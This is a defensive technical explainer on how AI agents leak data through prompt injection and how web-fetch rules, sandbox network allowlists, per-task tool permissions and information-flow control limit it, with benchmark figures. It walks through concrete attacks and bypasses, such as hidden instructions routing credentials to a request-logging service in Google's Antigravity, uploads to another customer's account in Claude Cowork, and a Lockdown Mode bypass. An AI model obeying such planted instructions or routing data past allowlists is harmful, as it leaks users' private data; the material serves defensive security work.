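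On October 20 Anthropic also let an organization's administrators set their own list or turn web fetch off. Every address, including any reached through a redirect, must pass both the organization's list and the agent's. A developer can therefore tighten the organization's restrictions but not loosen them, just as a second CSP on a response can only add restrictions.

### OpenAI's check against a public index

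OpenAI considered restricting ChatGPT's fetches to a list of well-known sites but found this insufficient, partly because a listed site can redirect to an unlisted one. It also expected a strict list to produce frequent warnings, which can train people to click through them without thinking. In January 2026, it described the method it uses instead, which checks whether the exact address is already in its index of the public web.

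A crawler, a program that finds public pages much as a search engine does, builds the index without access to users' conversations or accounts. This independence is essential because if addresses from conversations were added to the index, one might contain somebody's private data.

When OpenAI asks the user to confirm an address that is not in the index, it displays the address and warns that the address may include information from the conversation. The check therefore still depends on human judgment for addresses it cannot verify, including legitimate addresses of new pages and private documents that are not in a public index.

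OpenAI calls the mechanism Safe Url and presents it as a backstop for cases where an attacker convinces the model to send the data. In most of the attacks OpenAI knows of, the model refuses. By March 2026 OpenAI also used Safe Url for navigation and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and for searches and navigation in Deep Research, a feature that compiles reports from many web pages.

OpenAI added this protection late. A researcher had told the company about data theft through automatically loaded addresses nearly three years before writing Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, and had found little interest in fixing it. Microsoft received the same report about Bing Chat and restricted images with a CSP in May 2023. The researcher welcomed OpenAI's new openness about its defenses.

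The index check also has a weakness similar to the one in Anthropic's rule. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, the check makes attacks more complex, but the agent's choice of which public addresses to fetch can still reveal information. The researcher suggests storing copies of pages, so that a site's owner does not see a new request each time the agent reads one, and refusing repeated visits to the same address within a session.

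OpenAI promises only that the agent will not quietly leak a user's data through the address it fetches. A page in the index can still contain false information or hidden instructions, since anyone can publish a page and wait for the crawler to find it.

### Lockdown Mode and cached pages

OpenAI goes further in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's outside connections. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting on February 13 for companies, schools, healthcare providers and other organizations. On June 4, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to small-business accounts that customers manage themselves.

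In this mode, ChatGPT browses only cached pages, which are copies that OpenAI has already stored. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker's server receives nothing, whatever address the model requests. This works only if the system never contacts the live site when it lacks a copy, because that request could carry data to the attacker.

This protection limits much of what ChatGPT can do. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, search results may be out of date or unavailable. ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers, and it cannot download files for analysis. Deep Research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites, are off. On personal accounts, the mode also blocks live access to connected services, and changes made through them, where these conflict with its protections. Users can still upload files and generate images, and the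 mode does not change ChatGPT's memory. They can also turn the mode off for a single chat, which removes the protection in that chat.

In company-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable every connected app. Administrators have to choose which apps and actions to permit. OpenAI advises them against permitting any action that makes a change, even in a trusted app, unless they can confirm that an attacker would not see the result. Turning on the mode in ChatGPT also does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

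OpenAI says most users do not need Lockdown Mode. Willison (2026) infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against determined attackers. OpenAI's explanation supports this. The company turns some features off entirely in Lockdown Mode because it cannot give strong guarantees about them, and those features are available in the default settings. Most users may still be safe enough without the mode, but mainly because few attackers would put that much effort into attacking an ordinary account.

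In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that the security company Check Point had bypassed Lockdown Mode through ChatGPT's preview of web code, and that OpenAI had patched the flaw on its servers. The preview gave data a way out that the limit to cached browsing did not cover. OpenAI's help page accordingly says that the mode does not guarantee against data theft. Hidden instructions in a cached page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong.

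### What each design trusts

The designs differ mainly in what makes an address acceptable.

| Design | What the agent may open | Work it prevents | Leakage that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's chat since the 2026 repair | Addresses from the user or the search tool | Following links from one page to the next | Whatever the choice among these addresses reveals |
| Claude Managed Agents since October 2026 | Addresses from the user, search results or pages already fetched | Opening links found only in files or other tools' output | The same, with more addresses to choose from |
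| A domain list | Any address on a listed domain | Reading the rest of the web | Data that outsiders can collect through a listed domain |
| OpenAI's link check | Addresses in the public index, or ones the user approves | Opening new or private pages without asking | The choice among public addresses, and mistaken approvals |
| Lockdown Mode | Stored copies only | Live browsing and several other features | Leaks through apps or other parts of the product |

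The first, second and fourth designs stop the model from writing private data into an address, which is the simplest and most productive attack. Each still lets the agent choose among some pages, and its choices can reveal something to whoever runs the servers. Developers can reduce this leakage by permitting fewer addresses or, in Anthropic's tool, by limiting the number of fetches with `max_uses`, but only cached browsing removes the live request.

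A domain list lets the model fetch any address it composes on a listed domain, so the list alone is only as safe as the domains on it. It works well with a rule about where addresses came from, because an attack has to get past both.

### The support assistant and the courier's website

The company with the support inbox needs its assistant to read one kind of page, the courier's tracking pages. Cached copies are useless because a parcel's status changes during the day. A public index would not help much either, because it is unlikely to include a tracking page made for one customer. The assistant would have to ask for approval each time a page was missing from the index, and no employee is watching while it works through the inbox.

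Anthropic's rule for Managed Agents is a better fit. When a complaint arrives, the company's ordinary software looks up the order and puts the address of its tracking page in the message that starts the assistant's task. The assistant reads the complaint itself through a separate inbox tool, so links in the complaint do not count as permitted addresses. The company also restricts the fetch tool to the courier's tracking site:

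```
{"name": "web_fetch", "allowed_domains": ["tracking.example.net"]}
```

The assistant can now open the tracking page and learn that the parcel is delayed at a depot. If the hidden passage in the complaint causes it to put other customers' details into an address on the attacker's server, the harness blocks the request because the address has not appeared in a permitted place. The domain list would block it too. This second check matters if a developer later pastes whole emails into the starting message to save a step, because the attacker's links would then count as the user's and pass the first check.

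The assistant may still follow links on the tracking page, but only within the courier's site. The company therefore has to make sure the site has no page where outsiders can read what visitors send. The restriction also means that if a customer sends a link to another courier's website, the assistant cannot open it and an employee has to check that parcel.

These rules cover only the fetch tool. The assistant also runs code to go through customers' spreadsheets, and that code can open its own network connections unless its sandbox blocks them.

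## Network allowlists around an agent's sandbox

Builders run an agent's code in a sandbox with no direct route to the network, so that every request it makes has to go through a program they control.

### One request, step by step

Anthropic documents how the sandbox of Claude Code, its coding agent, handles a command that downloads a software package. On Linux, the operating system starts the command in a separate network environment with no connection to the machine's own network. On a Mac, it blocks every connection except the one to a proxy, a program that makes requests for other programs and runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox.

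Settings in the command's environment direct it to the proxy, and the command gives the proxy the name of the host to connect to. If the name is on a list of allowed domains, the proxy looks up the host's IP address, opens the connection and passes the data along. If it is not, the command usually waits until the user approves or refuses the host. In one mode a separate model decides instead, and under a strict setting the proxy refuses immediately.

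The sandbox's lack of a direct route to the internet is as important as the allowlist. Without that route, a program that ignores the proxy settings, as most database drivers do, cannot connect even to an allowed host. Security engineers call this approach default-deny because any kind of connection that nobody anticipated fails. Connection Allowlists apply the same principle to web pages.

A default-deny policy also blocks legitimate tools, such as a database client. Anthropic's remedy is to run the client's command outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access to files and the network. If that command runs a script the agent can edit, a misled agent can change the script to run its own code outside the sandbox.

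NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the company's AI security testers, explains why the operating system should enforce these limits. The harness can inspect a command before it starts, but not any programs the command then starts. The operating system's limits apply to those programs too.

### Keeping the list out of the agent's reach

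An agent that can edit the allowlist can be misled into adding the attacker's host. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks changes to its settings files, even in folders where the agent may otherwise write. It also protects files that the computer runs automatically, such as shell startup files, because code placed there would later run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends that users not be able to approve exceptions to this kind of protection. Claude Code allows no exceptions unless the user turns off the sandbox's file restrictions entirely.

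Some users turn off the file restrictions because they only want to control where commands connect. Anthropic warns that a command could then rewrite its own settings and have wider access the next time it runs. The network allowlist therefore depends on the file restrictions.

An attacker might also supply the agent's settings, since developers often download other people's projects and these can include such settings. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Claude Code used to read some of these settings before the user had decided whether to trust the project. In one case, a project's settings could start code at launch. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's decision. A trusted project can still loosen parts of the sandbox unless an administrator has made the sandbox mandatory.

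When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. Depending on the mode, the retry needs approval from the user or a separate model, or it runs without any approval. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` removes this option.

### What the proxy cannot see

As on a web page, looking up a host can leak a little data through the host's name, so NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to trusted servers. Claude Code's proxy looks up a name only after finding it on the allowlist, so sandboxed code should not be able to leak data through the names of unlisted hosts.

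The owner of a domain chooses which address its name resolves to, so a permitted name could lead to a private machine inside the company. Claude Code's proxy refuses names that resolve only to the user's own machine, but it allows names on the company's internal network. The proxy in OpenAI's Codex blocks both by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes this check as "best-effort", because a hostile owner can change the address between the check and the connection. OpenAI advises anyone worried about this to add controls at a lower level of the network.

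Redirects are easier to handle if all traffic has to go through the proxy, because a program that follows a redirect makes a new request and the proxy checks the new host too. A harness that checks only the address the agent asked for could miss the second request. Neither the proxy nor the harness can check a request that a permitted server makes itself, which is how Microsoft's preview service relayed data in EchoLeak.

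Claude Code's proxy does not normally decrypt HTTPS traffic, so it cannot see which page a program requests, what data it sends or whose account it uses. The proxy also relies on the host name that the program supplies, and Anthropic acknowledges that code in the sandbox could potentially exploit this to reach a host that is not on the list. A proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic gives stronger protection, but developers have to provide one themselves. Claude Code's experimental setting for decryption does not inspect the contents.

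The proxy can also have bugs. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a security advisory, describes one in the software behind Claude Code's sandbox. An empty list of allowed domains should have blocked all traffic, but the sandbox did not properly enforce the restriction and could leave the network open until Anthropic released a patch. In May 2026, ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026) reported a patch for a flaw that could have let traffic past the proxy to unapproved hosts.

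### How the defaults compare

Default settings matter because many users never change them. The table shows what code run by each of five agents can reach before a user changes a setting or approves a request.

| Agent | Default network access for the agent's code |
|---|---|
| Claude Code on a developer's machine | Unrestricted, because the sandbox is off. Once the user turns it on, the list of allowed hosts starts empty |
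| Codex on a developer's machine | None |
| Codex in OpenAI's cloud | Open during setup, none once the agent starts work |
| GitHub's Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's own services and a recommended list of software sources |
| Cursor's cloud agents | Any host |

Codex has the strictest defaults. In the cloud, setup scripts first download the software the project needs, with full internet access. OpenAI then removes any secrets that the user configured for setup, and the agent starts work offline. The agent therefore has neither those secrets nor an internet connection when it might read a malicious instruction.

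Some tasks need the network later on. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives users three starting points: an empty list, a preset list of 71 domains that developers commonly download software from, or no restriction at all. On a developer's own machine, two settings work together:

```
[sandbox_workspace_write]
network_access = true

[features.network_proxy]
enabled = true
domains = { "packages.example.com" = "allow" }
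```

The first setting gives commands network access, and the second limits that access to the listed host. Adding only the first leaves access unrestricted, and the second has no effect without the first. OpenAI also restricts Codex's network access in its own work, with an internal policy that permits expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

By default, GitHub lets its agent install software during a task. Its recommended allowlist covers the main sources of operating system packages and programming libraries. When the firewall blocks a request, the agent adds a warning to its proposed code change. The warning shows the blocked address and the command that made the request, so a reviewer can notice an attack or an address missing from the list. Since April 2026, organizations have been able to stop individual projects from adding entries, according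 to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), but by default this is still set separately for each project.

Cursor's *Security & Network* warns that its cloud agents run all commands without asking, which creates a risk of data theft when network access is unrestricted. Users can switch to an allowlist, and enterprise customers can make it compulsory.

Some of these limits do not cover everything an agent does. Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands and the programs they start. Its fetch tool follows separate permission rules, so it may still reach a host missing from the sandbox's list. GitHub's firewall does not cover setup steps or the separate servers that give the agent extra tools. NVIDIA recommends putting everything the agent starts inside the sandbox.

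The products also differ in how long an approval lasts. In Claude Code, approving a new host normally opens it for the rest of the session. NVIDIA advises against this because an attacker can later exploit a legitimate approval, and wants the user to approve each connection. But each extra prompt makes careless approval more likely. InfoQ reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that the sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84%. NVIDIA recommends a narrow allowlist of routine destinations to keep prompts rare enough for users to read.

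Careful approval does not help if an attacker deceives the user. In a test at Anthropic, an employee fell for a phishing message and gave Claude Code a plausible-looking instruction to collect cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. A strict network allowlist that did not include the address would have blocked the transfer, no matter who gave the instruction.

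### The Silent Egress experiment

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) compared network allowlists with warnings in an agent's instructions. They built a simple agent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and put a made-up secret in its context. The user always asked for a summary of a web page that contained instructions to send the secret to the researchers' server.

They varied where the instructions appeared on the page, whether the agent reached the page through redirects, and whether it was told to send the secret in one piece or four. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The agent sent data to the server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary looked normal, so a check of the agent's answers would have missed the leak. The agent never contacted the server in 120 further runs with harmless pages.

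The researchers then tested defenses on one of the combinations that had always succeeded, again with 30 runs for each. The table shows most of their results.

| Defense | Agent tried to send data | Data reached the server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the agent's standing instructions | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Markers around the untrusted text | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and markers together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
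| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" in addresses | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text in addresses | 0% | 0% |

The warning told the model never to follow instructions from web content. It reduced leakage from 100% to 67% (20 of 30 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 81%). Adding the markers reduced it to 17 runs, but a difference of three runs could easily be chance.

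With the allowlist in place, the agent tried to send the secret in every run, and the list blocked every attempt. This result follows from the test's design. The researchers allowed four domains and chose a destination server that was clearly not among them. An allowlist that compares names correctly will always block such a server, so thousands more runs would give the same result.

The experiment therefore shows that an allowlist can protect data even when the model follows the attacker's instructions every time. It does not estimate how often an attacker could get data out through a listed host. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and mention compromised websites and forwarding pages as possible routes.

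The results for the two filters are harder to interpret, and they are weak evidence until someone explains why the model made fewer attempts to send data. Attempts fell from 100% to 23.3% with one filter and 0% with the other, yet a filter that checks an address after the model has written it should not affect how often the model tries. The researchers suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when the filter is active, but their description doesn't explain how the model would know about the filter.

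The leakage rates are also weak evidence about current products, because the model was small, its standing instructions were minimal, and the secret was in plain view. The researchers argue that more capable models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The recent results for Claude models suggest the opposite, although they also show that determined attackers sometimes succeed.

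### Two lists that let data out

Google's Antigravity could leak data because its allowlist included a service that an attacker could use. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* reported in November 2025 that hidden text in an online programming guide could make the agent collect a developer's credentials and code. The agent then sent them out by opening an address in its browser.

The browser's default allowlist included a public request-logging service, so the attacker could read the data there. Developers use such services for testing, which may be why it was on the list. The allowlist check worked correctly, but the entry was unsafe for an agent with access to private data.

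Another safeguard failed in the same test. Antigravity's file reader refused to open the credentials file, so the agent read it with a terminal command. The restriction applied to only one tool, whereas an operating system rule could have blocked both. PromptArmor also found three other ways to send data out without the browser, so removing the logging service from the allowlist would not have prevented all data theft. Google warned new users about the risk of data theft, and PromptArmor reported no fix.

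Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which blocked almost all outside hosts. The allowlist included Anthropic's own API, an obvious host to trust. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that a document with hidden instructions could make the agent upload a user's files to another customer's Anthropic account.

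The network check tested only whether the host was permitted. Anthropic's API accepts files from any customer with a valid key, and the hidden instructions supplied another customer's key. The user did not have to approve the upload. PromptArmor's main demonstration used Claude Haiku, but the same weakness let data out in a test with the more resistant Opus 4.5. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the problem in Claude's chat before Cowork existed, and according to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it.

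Anthropic has since fixed Cowork by checking the credential as well as the host. InfoQ reports that a proxy in the virtual machine now accepts only the session token issued to that machine, so a request with another customer's key fails. The proxy also blocks headers that could make a server fetch something on the agent's behalf. The proxy runs in the same virtual machine as the agent's code, so Anthropic has to ensure that the code cannot alter or bypass it.

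Other sandboxes have similar entries. Docker's *Policies* describes a "Balanced" preset for its agent sandboxes that permits the APIs of AI providers along with common software sources. A stricter preset blocks those APIs until the user allows them. Companies that use the "Balanced" preset should check whether the permitted APIs would accept an API key from outside the company.

### Why a host name does not identify an account

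A host name leads to a company's servers, which may serve millions of customers. The service usually identifies the customer behind each request by the URL path or a credential, and a host allowlist checks neither.

PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) applies this to hosts that developers commonly permit. Anyone can publish a package on npm, the main source of JavaScript libraries, or create a public project on GitHub. An agent that needs to download software from these sites could also upload private data to them. OpenAI's preset list for Codex includes both sites, and GitHub's recommended list also covers the main sources of JavaScript libraries.

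Wildcards add to the problem because cloud storage companies often give each customer a name under a shared domain. An entry for the whole domain permits every customer's storage, including an attacker's. To avoid this, Cursor tells users to list the exact storage address where its agents upload screenshots and logs, instead of a wildcard for the region.

The same allowlist entry can also match different hosts in different products. An entry for `example.com` includes all its subdomains in GitHub's firewall, but matches only that host in Codex on a developer's machine, so a team that copies its list from Codex to GitHub may permit more than it intended.

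### Rules for paths, methods and credentials

An allowlist rule that matches URL paths can separate customers who share a host. GitHub lets administrators permit one folder of a package server, such as `https://packages.example.com/project-1/`, and the firewall blocks the other folders. Such a rule helps only if the service gives each customer or project a different path. It would not have helped with Cowork if every customer uploads files to the same path on Anthropic's API and only the key differs.

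Rules can also limit a web request's method, which states the kind of action requested. In the cloud version of Codex, users can restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which programs normally use to read data. This should stop most uploads to package sites while still allowing downloads. But data can still leave in a request's URL, as Superhuman's emails did through a Google form. The rule also blocks some legitimate work, such as publishing a finished package.

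Credentials identify the account most directly. A proxy can accept only the company's own credential, as in Cowork's fix. The company has to set this up for each service, because services send credentials in different ways.

Protecting the company's credentials from theft requires another measure. In Claude Code, developers can give commands a meaningless placeholder instead of a real key. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the key only when a request goes to a permitted host, so a command that prints or copies the placeholder does not reveal the key. Anthropic explained the principle in an overview quoted by Willison (2026): "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated". Placeholders do not protect other private data in the sandbox or prevent a command from uploading that data with an attacker's key.

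The proxy has to decrypt an encrypted request before it can apply any of these rules or replace a placeholder. The sandbox must then accept the proxy's certificate, and some common tools on a Mac do so only if the developer loosens the network isolation. Some requests contain a signature calculated from the key. Claude Code's proxy can recalculate ordinary signatures for Amazon's cloud service, but not those on streaming uploads, so those uploads fail. The proxy also becomes a more valuable target because it handles the decrypted traffic and the real keys.

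This extra work is worthwhile when the agent needs a host that outsiders can also use. For a host that serves only the company, listing its exact name provides most of the protection with much less work.

### The support assistant and customers' spreadsheets

The spreadsheets that the support assistant's code processes are as untrusted as customers' emails, because any cell can contain hidden instructions. The assistant may also have read other customers' details before writing the code, and could include them in it.

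Adding up columns does not require the internet, so the company gives the sandbox no network access. Its developers install the spreadsheet software before any customer data is present, much as Codex does during setup. The harness then copies the spreadsheet into the sandbox, runs the code and retrieves the result. If a calculation needs current exchange rates, the harness downloads them and adds them to the sandbox as a file.

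Suppose the hidden passage in the complaint about the late parcel makes the assistant write code that sends customers' details to the attacker's server. The code runs but can't connect because it has no route to the server. The company doesn't have to recognize the server's name or detect anything suspicious in the code.

Later, the support team wants the assistant to save large reports in the company's cloud storage. A developer suggests adding the storage provider's host to an allowlist so that the code can upload them. But if the provider uses the same host for all its customers, an attacker could have an account there too. The company could use a decrypting proxy to require its own credential, but it would be simpler for the harness to upload each report after the code has finished, to a folder that the developers chose in advance. The sandbox then stays offline.

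The company also creates a new sandbox for each message and deletes it afterward, so code that processes one customer's spreadsheet cannot find files left over from another customer's. Anthropic does something similar for code in Claude's chat, where files last only for one session.

The harness returns the result to the assistant, which can copy it into an email. The sandbox does not restrict the email tool, so the company has to limit that tool separately.

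## Restricting which tools an agent may use

An agent's tools for sending email, looking up customers, issuing refunds and deleting messages work outside the sandbox. The model uses them by writing tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and fill in its arguments, such as an email's recipient. The harness can check each call and allow it, refuse it or ask a person.

The check should follow least privilege, an old principle of computer security under which a program gets only the powers its task requires. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that needs a tool for sending email when asked to email Alice an update, but not when asked to summarize unread emails. If the agent has the tool while summarizing, hidden instructions in one of those emails can make it send private data to a stranger.

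*Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes a similar attack on a real product. Brave's security team hid instructions in a web page and asked Perplexity's Comet browser to summarize it. Comet then took actions on other sites, including fetching a one-time password from the user's email. Browsers normally stop one site's page from acting on another site, but that protection didn't apply because Comet was acting as the user.

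### Fixed permissions

The simplest arrangement is a list that the developer or user writes once. For the support assistant, it might look like this in simplified form:

```
allow: read_message, look_up_order
ask:   send_email, issue_refund
deny:  delete_message
```

Suppose an employee opens the complaint about the late parcel and asks the assistant to summarize it. The hidden passage causes the assistant to call `send_email` with other customers' details and an outside address. Because the tool is under `ask`, the harness shows the call to the employee, who has to notice that something is wrong. If the company had put the tool under `allow`, the email would have gone out. Under `deny`, the harness would have refused the call, but the assistant could never answer a customer.

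The list of allowed tools has to cover every task the assistant might get, so it usually includes more than the current task needs. It helps to put conditions on the arguments, such as a cap on refunds, but when the employee wants a summary, the assistant can still propose sending email.

Fixed rules work better as a minimum set of restrictions that no other rule can loosen. For example, Progent lets a company forbid certain tool calls for all tasks, and rules written for a single task cannot override the ban.

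### Rules written for each task

Progent adds rules specific to each task. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a model receives the user's request and the list of available tools, and writes rules stating which tools the task needs and with which arguments. Ordinary code then refuses any tool call that no rule allows.

For the employee's request, one rule would be enough:

```
allow read_message when id == 4172
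```

The assistant reads message 4172, follows the instructions in the hidden passage and calls `send_email`. No rule mentions that tool, so the harness refuses the call without asking anyone. It returns an error message, and the assistant can still write the summary.

A user's request does not always make clear which tools the agent will need. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email from Alice. The initial rules allow the agent only to find that email. The instructions are to summarize recent mail and post the summary to Slack, which takes three more tools. The model therefore has to revise the rules after reading outside text, some of which an attacker may have written.

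Progent handles this by comparing the old rules with the new ones. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that rules *P* allow, the harness applies new rules *P′* automatically only when

*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*,

that is, when they permit nothing that the old rules did not. An SMT solver, a program that can prove whether any values satisfy a set of conditions, makes the comparison. Any other change needs approval, from a person or from a setting the user has chosen. A misled model can propose permission for the attacker's call but cannot grant it.

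*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) describes a system that also derives its rules from the user's request before any tool runs. The user can then edit the rules and must confirm them. If the rules neither allow nor forbid a call, the user decides whether to allow it.

In ClawGuard's worked example, the user asks the agent to summarize blog posts and save the summary in a reports folder. The confirmed rules let the agent fetch pages from the blog and write to that folder, but forbid shell commands. One post contains instructions to read the user's private login key and send it away. The agent tries to comply, but this requires a shell command and access to a protected folder, and ClawGuard forbids both. The agent then saves the summary as asked.

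### When the model writes the wrong rules

An attacker cannot influence rules that a model wrote before reading the attacker's text, but the model can still misjudge the task. It may write rules so narrow that the agent cannot finish legitimate work, or so broad that the harness allows a call it should have refused.

The choice of model matters. When Zhao and colleagues refused every request for approval, agents using ClawGuard lost 8.1% of their completed tasks with GPT-5.4 and 21.6% with DeepSeek-V3.2. They suggest that stronger models write more precise rules. Shi and colleagues had several models write the rules, and attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time with all of them and 1% of the time with the best.

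*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete rules, and that a malicious tool result could lead the model to relax them. Progent's approval step prevents this if whoever approves the changes refuses the bad ones. But any system of this kind depends on correct and complete rules. ClawGuard's users can catch a mistake in the rules before the task starts, but only if they can tell from a list of folders and web addresses what the agent will need.

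### Testing task rules on AgentDojo

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It gives the agent 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office workspace, travel service, bank and Slack account. The attacks are instructions planted in material the agent will read, such as an email or a bank transaction. Researchers record how often the agent carries out the attacker's goal and how many of the user's tasks it completes. The attacks are fixed and not adapted to any particular defense.

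With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), a similar benchmark with ten scenarios, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. In these tests, every proposed loosening of the rules was approved automatically, to represent a careless user. Most of the reduction on AgentDojo came from the initial rules, which lowered attack success to 2.5% without updates.

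Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks adapted to Progent. Two added text meant to make the model loosen the rules, and one used a program that searches for effective attacks. Success rates rose only slightly. These results are better evidence than those from the fixed attacks, although Progent has not been tested against human attackers like those in Nasr and colleagues' competition.

In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) tested Progent against 629 AgentDojo attacks and found a less favorable trade-off between security and task completion. Without a defense, an agent running on GPT-4o mini completed 68 of the 97 ordinary tasks, and 31.5% of the attacks succeeded. With Progent, the agent completed 59 tasks, and 3.8% of the attacks succeeded. Ma and Schmid built a competing system, and they had to adapt Progent's code to their tests, which may explain part of the nine-task drop.

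The AgentDojo results are weak evidence of how well ClawGuard works, because the newer models in Zhao and colleagues' tests already resisted the benchmark's attacks. Without a defense, between 0% and 3.1% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With ClawGuard, none did, though in InjecAgent, a similar benchmark, a few attacks still worked on two of the five models.

ClawGuard made more difference on SkillInject, which hides the attacker's instructions in skills (files that describe how to do a job), and on MCPTox, which hides them in tool descriptions. Averaged over the five models, attack success fell from 34% to 8% on SkillInject and from 38% to 11% on MCPTox. Zhao and colleagues took all of these attacks from existing benchmarks and did not adapt any of them to ClawGuard.

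### Rules that follow the data

A rule about tools and arguments does not track where the arguments came from. If a task requires emailing a customer, a call can satisfy the rule and still include another customer's records. Information-flow control addresses this by labeling each piece of data with its origin and keeping the label as the data moves between tools.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, divides the work between two models, following a pattern Willison proposed in 2023. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that a privileged model sees the user's request but no outside material, and writes a program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads outside material when the program needs it to, but cannot call tools. The software that runs the program records which data each value depends on, and checks those records against a policy before every tool call.

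The program for the employee's request might look like this:

```
message = read_message(4172)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize this message", message)
show(summary)
```

The hidden passage reaches only the quarantined model. That model may write a bad summary, but it has no email tool and the program has no code that sends email, so the attacker's email call never arises to be allowed or blocked.

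If the employee had asked for the summary to be sent to a colleague, the program would contain a line that sends it. The policy could then require that the recipient's address come from the employee's request and that the colleague be allowed to read everything the summary was based on.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the agent decide what to do step by step instead of writing the whole program in advance. Each piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two.

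When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, or have a quarantined model summarize it, without reading the text itself. The support assistant could therefore produce the summary without seeing the hidden passage. If the assistant did open the message, FIDES would mark the whole conversation as untrusted. The harness would then refuse a call to `send_email`, even if the passage had persuaded the assistant to make one.

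Some tasks depend on what the untrusted text says, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email asks for one. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. An attacker might still cause a wrong answer, but a single yes or no is too short to contain an instruction.

### What following the data costs

With GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent in AgentDojo and none on FIDES. They used the benchmark's own attack, without adapting it to FIDES. They also labeled a type of data, such as the body of an email, as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not how often a company would get them right, since it has no such list of everything attackers will use.

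The share of tasks completed fell in all four environments:

| AgentDojo environment | Ordinary agent | FIDES with its checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% |

The average across the four fell from 84% to 50%. Costa and colleagues emphasize that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but the same kind of checks had cut that agent's average to 42%. For a company with no such checks now, the drop from 84% is the relevant one. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, used FIDES's variables better and completed more tasks.

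Many of the failures were by design. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES cannot distinguish a file the user wants the agent to follow from one an attacker has altered, so it blocks the action.

CaMeL's losses look at least as large. In Ma and Schmid's tests, none of the 629 attacks succeeded against it, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 68 for the undefended agent. Again, these are a competitor's results with adapted code. Garby, Gordon and Sands, who also built a rival system, ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks (*The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026). Turning on its policy checks reduced successful runs from 32 to 18 out of 48 with GPT-5.2, and from 34 to 18 with another model.

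With those checks off, attacks in their tests succeeded in 5 of the 622 attacked runs that finished, compared with none of 588 with the checks on. Planning before reading therefore provided nearly all of the protection, and the checks caused nearly all of the additional loss. *SPA* (2026) reports a similar result for another system that plans first, where the checks eliminated the last four successful attacks out of 949 and cut task completion from 53% to 29%.

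That comparison probably makes the checks look less useful than they are. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking environment, the attacker needs a tool call that would never appear in a sensible plan for the task. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would instead try to change the arguments of calls already in the plan, which the checks are meant to prevent. None of these tests of CaMeL included attacks adapted in this way.

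Planning first can also fail without the checks. One task told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file contained, which put the file's author back in control of the agent.

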